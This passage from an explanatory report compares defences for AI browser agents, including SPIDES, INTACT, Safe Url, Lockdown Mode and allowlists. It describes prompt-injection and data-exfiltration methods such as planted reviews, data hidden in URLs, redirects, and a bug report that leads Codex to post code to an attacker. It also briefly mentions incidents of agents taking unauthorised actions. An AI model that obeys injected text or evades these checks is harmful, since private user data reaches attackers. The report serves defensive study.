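SPIDES then applies one of two rules to each action. The stricter rule covers clicking, navigating or submitting a form on a trusted site, where the user may have an account. SPIDES allows these actions only if no untrusted content has influenced them. The looser rule covers typing without submitting, and any action on an untrusted site. SPIDES allows these actions if no untrusted content has influenced them or if the receiving site has permission to read the data. It asks the user about any action that breaks the rule that applies to it, and always blocks tools that run arbitrary code.

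SPIDES's looser rule lets a user send private data somewhere new without extra questions, but it may not stop a leak caused by the agent's own mistake. SOPGuard would pause for that mistake if the data crossed between sites.

In the grocery example, suppose the recipe site is not on the user's trusted list. If the agent can handle the ingredients as placeholders, its context stays trusted. But if it has to read them to choose between products, its context becomes untrusted, and it needs approval for every later click on the shop's site.

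To test SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed collection of 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. For most attacks, they assumed that any model that received the attacker's instructions would obey them. The table combines their results across task and attack types.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SOPGuard | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks succeeding, no defence | Attacks succeeding, SOPGuard |
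|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 93.2% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 85.7% | 77.1% | 95.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.1% | 92.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 58.2% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 53.2% |

No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of the models. SPIDES lowered the share of tasks completed by 5 to 11 percentage points for three models, but raised it for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some tasks because the model received login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES prevented some of these blocks by hiding that material from the model.

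The 0% result depends on several assumptions. The researchers wrote the labels for MicroNet themselves, so the test does not show what happens when a website labels something incorrectly. They also simulated an ideal user who approved every request in ordinary tasks and refused any that an attacker had influenced. SPIDES asked for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

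Another result suggests that most of the protection comes from hiding untrusted content. The researchers extended UCM, an earlier system that also hides untrusted content, to keep the isolated model's answers hidden. This version also blocked every attack and never asked the user anything, but it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with every model. Letting the agent reveal content therefore seems mainly to help SPIDES complete more tasks, though it requires more approvals.

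Zverev and colleagues report that SPIDES cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, depending on the model, compared with $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

### Using what the browser knows about each element

In an ordinary browser, an element's type and origin determine what it can do. A heading cannot submit a form, regardless of its text, but that text can lead an agent to click the submit button elsewhere on the page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) proposes a system called INTACT to prevent this.

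INTACT first records which script created or changed each element, so it can separate the website's own content from that of third parties such as advertisers. The model then considers one element at a time. It receives the user's request, that element, and a short log of earlier actions that contains no text from other elements. Ordinary software checks that the element supports the proposed action, and asks the user before the agent acts on a third-party element. INTACT works in an unmodified browser and requires nothing from the website.

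The records also show a gap in Chrome's treatment of frames. Third-party scripts often write directly into the main page, and the browser then treats the content as part of the site's own origin. Across 1,270 home pages, the browser's normal method missed 58.7% of third-party elements. Hiding frames would not keep the agent from seeing an advertisement that a script writes into the main page.

Iqbal tested 1,091 attacks on copies of real pages, using a model told to follow injected instructions. With a conventional planner that read the whole page at once, 73.1% of the attacks succeeded. With INTACT, 12.8% led the agent to propose a step involving the attacker's content, and the worst result would have been a request for the user's consent.

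The design worked best against attacks that tried to make the agent act on some other part of the page, and only 8 of 545 got through the planner. When the attacker added a form field and asked the agent to fill it with private data, 132 of 546 attacks led to a proposed step. The planner never copied the data because it did not have it when deciding about the field.

INTACT would also interrupt users fairly rarely, since 979 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks involved no third-party element. Its main drawback is slow planning, which took a median of 83.2 seconds, compared with 2.5 for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that making calls in parallel would reduce this to 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version.

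The effect on task completion is less certain. For 3.7% of tasks, a model rated the conventional planner's plan as suitable but not INTACT's. It rated 10% of INTACT's plans as unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the conventional ones. The same model had written the plans, its ratings were uncertain for a third of them, and nobody carried the plans out.

Some tasks do not fit the design. The planner cannot compare values in different elements, so it would struggle to pick the cheapest of three couches. It also plans for one page at a time, so in the grocery example, the model would not have the recipe's ingredients when it considered the shop's search box, unless the user had typed them into the request.

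### Misusing a site that the task needs

Keeping an agent away from the user's bank does not prevent attacks through the grocery site it has to use. For example, a stranger could post a review there containing an instruction to send the order to a different address.

Agent Origin Sets would not prevent this, because the shop is on the read-writable list. Chrome would have to rely on the critic, its page classifier or a confirmation from the user. SOPGuard would not prevent it either, because the labels match when the agent types the new address into the same shop site that supplied it.

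ceLLMate would stop the change if the task's policies covered only the shopping cart. But if the review asked for an unwanted product instead, adding it would be a permitted action. INTACT would not show the review to the model when it decided about the address field, so the review's text could not influence that decision. SPIDES would hide the review if the shop had labelled it correctly, and if the agent revealed it, any later click on the shop's site would need approval.

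Zverev and colleagues' main criticism of earlier systems is that a boundary between origins blocks some harmless transfers and allows some harmful ones. In one MicroNet task, the agent had to look up a product from a deals site on a price-comparison site. SOPGuard asked for approval in all 25 runs, while SPIDES needed no approval in 21 of 25. In one attack, a private message on a social network contained an instruction to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. Both pages were on the same site, so SOPGuard did not intervene and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs, whereas SPIDES blocked it every time.

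SPIDES is not especially good at telling apart recipients on the same site. In the profile attack, its rules would have let an agent that had read the message type the email address into the profile, because the network was allowed to read it, but would have blocked the click to save the change. SPIDES assumes that filling in a form does nothing until the agent submits it, so a site that saves text automatically could be a problem. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may allow a leak to the wrong person on the same site.

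The criticism of SOPGuard is fair, but Wang and colleagues designed it to control data moving between origins, and it did so in their tests. The MicroNet attack rates are also for agents that follow almost every injection they read. A model that resists most injections would have lower attack rates with SOPGuard than those in the table, but the improvement would come from the model rather than SOPGuard.

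Zverev and colleagues also point out that ceLLMate does not track whether untrusted content influenced a permitted request. Meng and colleagues had already accepted this limitation. For example, if the user allows comments on GitLab, ceLLMate does not check what the agent writes in them. Meng and colleagues regard this as an unavoidable trade-off in permission systems, and suggest using more detailed policies or adding other defences alongside ceLLMate.

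### Who writes the rules

Both SPIDES and ceLLMate depend on websites to describe their own content or actions. Meng and colleagues compare a sitemap to API documentation and argue that developers have good reasons to provide one, since it protects their users. Zverev and colleagues compare their labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide, and they expect labelling to add little work for most operators.

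Iqbal doubts that this will happen, because websites have been slow to adopt other security measures. A site's owner also cannot label everything in advance, since third-party scripts add content while the page loads. Iqbal makes this objection to ceLLMate and UCM, but it also applies to SPIDES. On a trusted site, SPIDES treats unlabelled elements as trusted and public, so it would not protect the agent against a review that the owner forgot to label. Iqbal cites a test of UCM in which one mislabelled element raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%.

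INTACT does not need labels, but it trusts whatever the website's own server delivers. A stranger's review on a shop's site would usually count as the shop's content, so INTACT would not ask for consent before clicking a link in the review.

Berschadski says that company administrators using Chrome Enterprise Premium can also apply their existing data-loss prevention rules to agents, and that an agent cannot access data that the employee using it cannot open or export.

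These systems also have to deal with tasks whose needs become clear only along the way.

| System | Who sets the rules | What happens when the agent needs something new |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Origin Sets | Google, with a model judging relevance | The gating function checks the new origin |
| SOPGuard | Its designers, with one rule for all sites | The agent can visit any site, but needs approval to move data between sites |
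| ceLLMate | Developers, administrators or trusted third parties | The action fails until the user changes the permissions |
| SPIDES | Site operators, plus the user's list of trusted sites | The agent can continue unless an action breaks a rule, and then it asks the user |
| INTACT | Its designers, using web standards | The agent can act on new elements, but needs consent for third-party ones |

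ceLLMate is the strictest. It would accept "purchase a coffee maker on Amazon" but reject "purchase a coffee maker", because the second request does not say which site to use. This is safe, but people often want an agent precisely because they do not know where to look. Chrome's approach suits that kind of task better, though it relies on a model to recognise an irrelevant site.

SPIDES can handle an unfamiliar site without preparation, as long as the user has no account there. If the user has an account but forgot to list the site, SPIDES treats their private data on it as public and applies the looser rule to clicks and submissions. If the user lists a dishonest site, its operator can label an attacker's text as trusted.

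## Checking web addresses for leaked data

An agent can send private data to an attacker without typing anything into a page. To load a page, the browser sends its address to the website, and that address can contain other information. In a harmless example from OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links*, a user who lives in London asks where to find cars for sale nearby, and ChatGPT offers a link to a car search site with "London" at the end of the address. The city makes the link useful, but opening it also reveals to the site where the user lives.

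An attacker can use injected text to make the agent request a web address (URL) on the attacker's site, with an email address or a document title added to it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) calls this URL-based data exfiltration. Websites commonly log the URLs that visitors request, so the attacker only has to read the log. Other people may see the data too. Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs*, guidance from the web standards body W3C, explains that most software does not treat URLs as sensitive and that they appear in plain text in server logs and browser histories.

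Opening a page is a sink because the request sends data out. It looks like reading, though, so a control that prompts the user only about write actions would allow it.

### Requests the user never sees

The browser or app may make the request in the background to load an image or preview a link. The chat may show nothing sensitive, so the user has no reason to suspect a leak.

Many chat apps fetch posted links to show a title and a picture. Willison (2024), in *21st August 2024*, points out that a chatbot influenced by an attacker could post a link containing private data, and the app would send that data to the attacker by fetching the preview, before anyone clicked. Software that posts to Slack can switch off previews for its own messages.

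Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a similar weakness, which Willison described in May 2026. The agent could email the user without approval. Although these emails went only to the user, they could include images from outside websites, so opening one sent requests to those sites. A request could carry a link that let anyone download a file without logging in, so leaking one short address could expose a whole document.

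### Why a list of trusted sites falls short

OpenAI says that restricting the agent to well-known websites helps but does not prevent every leak, because many legitimate sites use redirects, which forward a visitor to another address. If the software checks only the first address, an attacker can route the request through a trusted site. According to the security company Tenable (2025), OpenAI's own earlier link check had this problem because it always accepted links on one search engine's domain that forwarded visitors elsewhere.

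Lists can also fail without a redirect. Willison has collected several cases:

- Superhuman's email assistant could load images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, so an attacker could collect data through a form.
- Salesforce's list still included a domain whose registration had expired, and security researchers registered it themselves.
- Claude Cowork's list included Anthropic's own service for developers, where an attacker could have an account and receive files.

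A list of trusted domains shows who runs a site, or once ran it, but not who can read the data sent there. On a large service, that could be any customer.

OpenAI also objects that people use far more of the web than a short list can cover, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings that users would learn to click through. The evidence on approval fatigue supports this concern.

### How OpenAI's check works

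The security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI in early 2023 that data could be leaked through web addresses, according to his Embrace The Red post *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Microsoft fixed the same flaw in Bing Chat that May by generally preventing images from loading. OpenAI added its first link check in December 2023 but left it out of some places, including the macOS and iOS apps. It published the principle behind the current check in January 2026.

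The check starts with a crawler, a program that finds public pages much as a search engine does and records their addresses in an index. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.

When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in the index. If it finds a match, it loads the page or image without asking the user. Otherwise, it treats the address as unverified and either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user before opening the link. The warning displays the address and a notice that the link may share information from the conversation with another site. The user can copy the link or open it anyway.

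This works because the crawler has no access to the conversation. If it has already found an address, the agent is unlikely to have built that address from the user's data. Adding the user's email address to a public link creates a new web address, which the index should not contain.

The software doesn't have to recognise the private data, unlike a filter that searches outgoing requests for email addresses or card numbers. Such a filter could miss data that the agent had encoded, but the encoded data would still make the address unfamiliar. Requiring an exact match also solves much of the redirect problem, because a forwarding link on a trusted site becomes a new address once someone adds private data to it, and so fails the check wherever it leads.

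### What the check does and does not guarantee

OpenAI's check is meant only to stop the agent from "quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. The data can still leave if the user accepts the warning, and the check does not cover anything the agent types into a form or sends in a message.

A public address can also reveal something about the user. The car site's London page is probably in the index, since it is the same for everyone in the city. ChatGPT could then load it automatically, and the site's operator would learn that someone was looking for cars in London.

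OpenAI says the check also doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy, that it contains no misleading or harmful instructions, or that it won't try to manipulate the user. An injection on a public page therefore still reaches the model, and the check limits only one of the ways the injection can do damage.

OpenAI says a public address is "much less likely" to contain the user's private data, but does not rule it out. Some private addresses become public by accident. Tennison describes how browser add-ons, link shorteners and other services can collect them, after which a search engine may list them.

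Outside researchers, including Rehberger, have found that these checks limit data leaks through web addresses but don't fully prevent them. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI's technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, also acknowledges a remaining weakness.

Even a good check protects only the features that use it. Rehberger warns that some developers at OpenAI may not know about the check or may fail to apply it. There is some reason to worry about gaps between features. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had extracted data through pop-ups despite Lockdown Mode, a flaw that OpenAI has since patched.

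### Safe Url

OpenAI calls its mechanism Safe Url. In March 2026, OpenAI described it more broadly, as a way to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way to do the task.

At that time, Safe Url covered page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for longer research tasks. It makes sense to include searches because the model writes the query, which can carry private data just as an address can. OpenAI takes a similar approach in Canvas and ChatGPT Apps, where the agent can create and use small applications. These applications run in a sandbox, a closed environment that can detect unexpected communications and ask for the user's consent.

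OpenAI's January and March posts probably describe the same test for web addresses, though they word it differently. The January post describes checking whether an address is already public, while the March post describes detecting information from the conversation. The March post refers readers to the January one for more about Safe Url, so "detecting" a leak in a web address probably means finding that the address isn't known to be public, without any proof that it contains private data. This would explain why the January warning says only that the link *may* include information from the conversation.

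Both posts came out before OpenAI retired Atlas, so they are not evidence that Safe Url covers every request in Atlas's successors, such as the ChatGPT extension for Chrome.

### Related rules in Chrome and Claude

Chrome also uses a fixed rule to check addresses written by the model. Parker says the rule restricts them to "known, public URLs". This is the same principle as OpenAI's, but Parker doesn't explain how Chrome decides that an address is known or what it does with one that isn't.

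The address check covers a gap that Agent Origin Sets would leave. In the grocery example, Agent Origin Sets alone would let the agent put unrelated private data in an address on the shop's site, because the shop's origin is acceptable.

Neither control stops all sharing. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that the feature can share information from the user's chat with websites. Some sharing is necessary, because an agent cannot fill in a delivery form without giving the shop an address.

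Anthropic uses a different test for Claude's web fetch tool, which retrieves a page's text without operating a browser. The test depends on where Claude got the address. *10th September 2025* (Willison, 2025) explains that when the tool came out in September 2025, it could fetch only addresses that had already appeared in the conversation, including those in the user's messages and earlier search results. Claude therefore could not build a new address from private data and open it.

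Willison warned that developers' software often places outside content inside what the model receives as the user's message, so an attacker's address could count as one the user had supplied. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting the tool to certain domains, but they must then find domains that an attacker cannot use to collect data.

By July 2026, the researcher Ayush Paul had found another problem, this time in the ordinary Claude chat app. The tool also accepted links from pages it had already fetched, and a hostile site used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already identified the flaw internally. According to Willison, the company fixed it by stopping the tool from following links from pages it has fetched.

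| Product | Addresses the software accepts | Legitimate addresses that may fail |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Exact matches in OpenAI's public index | New, personal or login-only pages |
| Gemini in Chrome, when the model writes the address | Known public addresses | Probably the same kinds of page |
| Claude's web fetch tool | Exact addresses from the user or from Claude's search tool | Links on a page that Claude has just read |

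Under its current rule, Claude can open a private link that the user pastes in, even if no public index contains it. But if an article links to the report it is based on, Claude must find the report through search or get its address from the user before opening it. OpenAI's rule, by contrast, lets the agent follow links across the public web but treats many private links as suspect.

### The cost for new, personal and login-only pages

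An address can be unfamiliar for many innocent reasons. The crawler may not have reached an article published a few minutes ago. The address of a hotel search may contain the user's exact dates, and the address of an order page may contain the order number. The crawler has no access to users' accounts, so it would not normally find pages that require a login.

Some private web addresses work without a login. Tennison calls them capability URLs, because anyone who has the address can use whatever it opens. Examples include links to password reset pages, private calendar feeds and polls for arranging a meeting. A public index should not contain these addresses.

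A user might ask an agent to read a private calendar feed whose address contains a long random code. The calendar company created the address, so opening it would reveal nothing new to the company. But software that checks only the index can't distinguish the code from private data that an attacker wants to steal. To avoid a false alarm, the software would need information about who created the address and what the code means.

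Users can avoid some of these warnings by entering the address in their message. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT then treats that address as safe for the chat session. This helps when the user already has a calendar link, but less when the agent finds the link while working through an inbox. Entering the address also removes a layer of protection if the user copied it from a malicious email.

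Some publishers also cause warnings by asking OpenAI not to index their sites. OpenAI then asks users to confirm every link to those sites in ChatGPT, including links to ordinary public articles.

OpenAI says Safe Url rarely intervenes, but gives no figure. Interventions may be more common for an agent that works in signed-in accounts, where many addresses are personal. Sending the agent to a different website avoids a warning and works well when several sites carry the same news, but it doesn't help when the user wants their own order page, because no other site has it.

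## Restricting web access, and what it costs in usefulness

An address check limits which live requests an agent may make. A stricter control blocks all live requests, which removes the need to check the safety of each one with a model or a list. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does this for most of ChatGPT. Milder settings block certain kinds of website, keep the agent out of the user's accounts, or confine it to approved sites. All of these controls prevent some useful work as well as attacks.

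### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI launched Lockdown Mode in February 2026 for its Enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and extended it in June to personal accounts and to Business accounts that customers set up themselves. Free accounts also have it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. The table lists its effects as OpenAI documented them in December 2026.

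| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only; results may be old or missing |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Deep research | Off |
| Images | ChatGPT does not fetch images from the web and may not show any in ordinary answers; users can still upload and generate them |
| Files | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, but can work on files the user uploads |
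| Canvas applications | The user cannot give them network access |
| Memory, file uploads, sharing a conversation | No change |
| Network access in Codex | No change |

OpenAI removes features that could send a request to an outside server. Image loading is one of them because an image's address can carry private data, as in the Copilot Cowork case. Uploaded files are still allowed because ChatGPT can read them without contacting an outside server.

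Cached browsing is more restrictive than OpenAI's address check, which lets ChatGPT request public pages from live websites. With cached browsing, the page comes from OpenAI's own store, so the site's operator receives no request. This makes browsing less useful, because a store of public pages presumably lacks the user's inbox and order history, and its copy of a news page or price list may be out of date.

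OpenAI describes these restrictions as deterministic, so an attacker gains nothing by finding more persuasive wording.

### Personal accounts and managed workspaces

Lockdown Mode's rules for connected apps depend on who runs the account, and OpenAI sets them for personal and self-serve Business accounts. The shopping agent and the Finances feature are unavailable there. In June, ChatGPT could still use connectors whose data it had already copied to OpenAI, but live connections and all write actions were off. The December wording is looser and rules out live access and write actions "when those actions conflict with its security protections". OpenAI does not list which actions conflict, so a user would have to try one to find out.

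In a managed workspace, such as a company's, an administrator creates a Lockdown Mode role and assigns people to it. If another role gives the same person more access, the stricter role applies. The administrator also chooses which apps and actions stay on in Lockdown Mode, using OpenAI's risk tiers as guidance.

OpenAI lets administrators keep apps available in Lockdown Mode because some important work relies on them. An employee in this mode may therefore have an app that can post comments or send messages. This makes the mode more practical for companies, but a company can tell little about an employee's exposure without knowing which apps are allowed.

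### Why it stops the theft but not the injection

Lockdown Mode blocks the last step of a data theft, when the data reaches the attacker. A cached page can contain the same hidden instructions as the live one, and so can an uploaded file. The model may still follow them, but it has fewer ways to send data out.

Blocking that step doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it doesn't protect the user from other harm. OpenAI's example is a malicious instruction in an uploaded file that makes ChatGPT give a wrong answer. Someone comparing suppliers could still receive a summary that one of them had manipulated.

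### What Lockdown Mode leaves open

Codex is the largest exception to Lockdown Mode, because it can work in the user's signed-in Chrome. If someone turns on Lockdown Mode and then asks Codex to update a customer's record in Salesforce, the mode doesn't protect them during that task. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the user can also open that browser from a Codex chat, so the exemption may extend to it too.

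On personal accounts, the user can also turn Lockdown Mode off for one chat, from a label next to the message box. It stays on everywhere else, so keeping it on by default is practical even for users who sometimes need a live page. However, if the agent has already read a hostile page in that chat, the page's text is probably still in its context when the user lifts the restrictions, so starting a new chat first would be safer.

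Memory also works as usual, so a false phone number from a cached page could in principle reappear in a later chat with live access.

OpenAI says data could still escape through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features, or new techniques. Researchers have already found one such route, the pop-up flaw that OpenAI patched.

### Blocked categories in Claude's extension

Anthropic's Chrome extension keeps live browsing but blocks some kinds of sites. As of late 2026, Claude cannot open adult sites or known piracy sites, and it asks before opening financial sites. Anthropic says it has probably missed some sites in these categories.

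The rule on financial sites was stricter in the August 2025 pilot, when Claude could not visit them at all, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* still lists banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the sites the extension may block by default. That line is probably left over from the pilot, because the company's permissions guide also describes sites Claude can use with approval for every action. But the troubleshooting page was edited more recently than the safety page, so a user who relies on the block should test it.

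Anthropic has also relaxed its rule on deletions. An earlier version of the permissions guide prohibited Claude from permanently deleting emails or files, even with permission. The current version allows it if the user explicitly agrees. Vendors can withdraw product restrictions like these as their confidence or their customers' demands grow.

Category blocks keep the agent off some sites where hostile pages are likely. They don't protect against malicious text in a stranger's review on an ordinary shop's site or in an email in the user's inbox, which are the cases that worry researchers most.

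### Approved-site lists and request types

Organisations can reverse the default and let the agent open only the sites they have approved. Administrators of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can set such a list, which overrides whatever the user allows. Anthropic recommends a restrictive list for organisations that handle sensitive data. If an organisation has enabled the settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, the extension is off by default. After an owner turns it on, Claude still cannot open any site until the owner allows specific ones or changes the default policy.

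An "allowlist" doesn't always limit an agent to the sites on it. In Codex's Chrome extension, OpenAI uses the word for sites that Codex may use *without asking again*. Codex can still ask to use any other site unless the user has blocked it, so an administrator who reads "allowlist" as a boundary would overestimate the protection.

Codex's cloud tasks, which run on OpenAI's servers, do have a real boundary. The agent's internet access is off by default. For users who turn it on, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes three settings for the domains the agent may contact: a list the user writes, a preset list of sites programmers commonly need, or the whole web. The scripts that prepare the workspace run before the agent starts and have full internet access so that they can install software.

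The user can also limit Codex to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally read a page or ask about it. This blocks types such as POST and DELETE, which normally submit or change something. OpenAI illustrates the risk with a bug report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Hidden text in the report leads Codex to send details of the user's code to an outside server in a POST request. Limiting request types would stop this particular leak, and so would the list of approved sites, unless the server is on it.

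The two limits work best together. Allowing only GET requests would still let data reach an attacker's site, because a GET request can carry private data in its address. A list of allowed domains alone would still let the agent post something on a large shared service such as GitHub, where an attacker can also have an account. With both limits, the agent can mostly just read from known sites. That suits a coding assistant that looks up documentation, but few shopping sites would let a customer check out using only GET requests.

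### Browsing while logged out

Another approach leaves the web open but takes away the agent's access to the user's accounts. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* explained that the agent in ChatGPT Atlas had a logged-out mode, which ignored existing cookies. In an October 2025 statement that Willison reproduced, OpenAI's security chief recommended this mode for any task that did not need an account. The security chief recommended logged-in use only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart, and advised against vague requests like "review my emails". Willison, usually a critic, called logged-out mode "very smart".

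Atlas is no longer available, and its successors handle logins differently. ChatGPT's cloud browser has its own cookies and does not use the accounts open on the user's device, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. The desktop app's built-in browser also has its own state, so both begin logged out. But logins in the cloud browser carry over to later tasks, so after a few months it may be logged in to many accounts. The user can remove logins for one site or all sites in the settings.

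Even when an agent is logged out and cannot read any account, an injection and an outgoing request are enough to extract the contents of a chat, as Trail of Bits showed. Connected apps add to the risk. For example, OpenAI suggests using the cloud browser to track a package with details from a connected email account, which brings private email and a live web page into the same task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* therefore advises users to disable apps they don't need and avoid sensitive logins.

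### Scam-site warnings

Browsers warned people about dangerous sites long before AI agents existed. Google Safe Browsing, which Chrome and several other browsers use, compares web addresses with lists of known phishing and malware sites and shows a warning before a listed page opens. Such a list could keep an agent from entering details on a known fake bank page. But it only flags sites, so it would miss the many injections that strangers post on legitimate ones. It would also miss scam sites that nobody has reported or detected yet.

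OpenAI's cloud browser has a check that covers fake sites too new to be on a list. Before ChatGPT asks the user to sign in, another model looks for signs of phishing in the request and in where the password would be sent. The user can also inspect the address and the live page. However, the automated check again relies on a model's judgement.

### One shopping task under four settings

Suppose a user wants an agent to compare the price of a couch at several shops and then buy it from the cheapest. Comparing prices requires current information but hardly any private data, while buying the couch requires the user's name, address and a way to pay.

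| Setting | What the agent can still do | What could still leak or go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Live and logged in | Check current prices, stock and member discounts, fill the cart and, in some products, pay once the user confirms | Order history, home address and anything else in the accounts it can reach; injected text could also change the item or the delivery address |
| Live and logged out | Check public prices and stock, and fill a guest cart where the shop offers one | Anything the user has told the agent, along with its memories and data from connected apps |
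| Approved sites only | Do the same work, logged in or out, but only at listed shops | Data cannot go directly to an unlisted site, but could end up in a public review or a message to a seller on a listed one |
| Cached only | Compare stored prices and descriptions, but not check stock or fill a cart | Very little through browsing; connected apps could still leak data, and a false price or review could mislead the user |

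The last step, payment, depends on the product. ChatGPT's cloud browser asks for confirmation before a payment. Claude's extension is not allowed to make purchases in any mode, so the user must check out by hand even when Claude is logged in to the shop. A Claude user therefore loses little by staying logged out for this task, perhaps a member discount and a saved cart.

An approved list works well if the user already knows where to shop, but the agent can't find a bargain at a shop that isn't on the list. Cached browsing is least reliable for prices, which may have changed since OpenAI stored the page. It is more useful for a couch's size or material, which change less often.

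A reasonable compromise is to let the agent compare prices while logged out, and have the user open the chosen shop in an ordinary browser and pay. This takes the user a few minutes when buying a couch, but it makes the agent much less useful for weekly groceries, because filling the cart and checking out are most of the work the user wanted to avoid.

### Whether to allow browser agents at all

The research firm Gartner recommended that companies block AI browsers until they could manage the risks adequately, and suggested that those with little tolerance for risk might need to block them for longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* quotes the Gartner report, *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*.

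Several of Gartner's concerns don't involve an attacker. An agent might book the wrong flight, or employees might have it complete their security training. Better resistance to injections would not solve those problems.

Companies can enforce at least part of a ban on AI browsers. Many already control which extensions their staff can install, and Anthropic lets administrators disable its extension across their organisation. Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) therefore went too far in calling a blanket ban "futile". Its argument was that the technology had already spread throughout companies, and later events partly support it. A company that blocked Atlas and Comet by name in 2025 would not have stopped an extension in Chrome, and OpenAI has since moved Atlas's functions into an extension and a desktop app.

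In May 2026, six government agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommended limits on AI agents instead of a ban. Their joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers AI agents in general, not only those that browse. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs doing at all before handing it to an agent.

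Taken literally, that advice would let an agent compare couches but not work through an employee's inbox. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six, added interim advice on August 20, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. It recommended sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and said formal guidance would follow, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

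Kohlbrenner advised ordinary people as well as companies not to trust the browsers with real credentials. Roesner told the University of Washington that competitive pressure was driving the releases and that making the browsers safe was "still an open question". According to the university's account, there was no clear way to fix the problems and keep the browsers' abilities. In the team's comparison, the least risky browser was also the most limited.

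Willison went further in August 2025, predicting that an agentic browser extension "cannot be built safely". He called the pilot's 11.2% attack success rate a catastrophic failure, but Anthropic later measured rates below 0.1%. The tests differ, but the improvement is real and weakens the argument he based on the 11.2% figure.

It does not resolve Willison's underlying objection that only completely reliable protection is enough. No test could show that a product meets this standard, and ordinary browsers, which people reasonably use for banking, don't meet it either. It is more useful to ask how much harm a successful attack would cause and whether the user could undo it. By that measure, a signed-in email account is much riskier than a guest shopping cart.

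Vendors justify broad use by pointing to layered defences, from training to checks on actions. Anthropic sells its extension on all its paid plans. OpenAI said in February that Lockdown Mode was "not necessary for most users" and was meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. This advice makes sense if the main danger is an attacker who picks a valuable target. It is less convincing for an injection on a public page, which reaches every agent that reads the page. Against those attacks, most users depend on OpenAI's other protections, and OpenAI had published no attack success rate for browsing when VentureBeat compared the companies' documents in June.

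The two sides differ less in their practical advice than in their conclusions. A user who followed all of Anthropic's advice would be doing most of what Kohlbrenner asked. Anthropic "strongly" advises against using Claude in Chrome for financial accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts with sensitive company data. It also recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, and tells users that they remain responsible for what Claude does.

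The main disagreement is about defaults. The extension runs in whatever profile the user installs it in, often one already signed in to email and a bank, and the newer side panel starts in automatic mode. The advice to use a separate profile is on a help page. Kohlbrenner's criticism is strongest against this setup, because users may never read about the most effective precaution, which they have to take themselves. The critics' case is much weaker against an agent that browses logged out, with no sensitive apps connected.

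### Missing evidence on usefulness

It is hard to tell how much these restrictions reduce usefulness, because the vendors' documentation describes what each setting turns off but not how losing it affects users. OpenAI's announcement of Lockdown Mode and its help page don't include figures for how many people turn it on, how many keep it on, or how often they switch it off for one chat. Anthropic's guides don't report how many users set up a separate profile or how many organisations use approved lists.

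The reasons users turn off Lockdown Mode for a single chat would be a better guide to its effect on usefulness than uptake alone, because people who choose the mode probably have more to lose than most users and may put up with more inconvenience. If users mostly turned it off to check prices or recent news, stale pages would be the main problem, and OpenAI could refresh its cache more often. A fresher cache would not help if they turned it off to send messages through an app.

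A direct comparison would give one agent the same everyday tasks under each of the four settings and record how many it finished, how long they took and how much the user had to do by hand. The research on SPIDES and SOPGuard measured task completion, but for new controls on test websites, not for the settings people have now.

Such a comparison would also need a fair baseline, because a live, logged-in agent fails some tasks too. OpenAI warns that some websites block its cloud browser and that some sign-in or payment steps don't work. A task that fails in Lockdown Mode might have failed without it, and counting such failures against the restriction would overstate how much it reduces the agent's usefulness.

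## Logs, audits and incident reports

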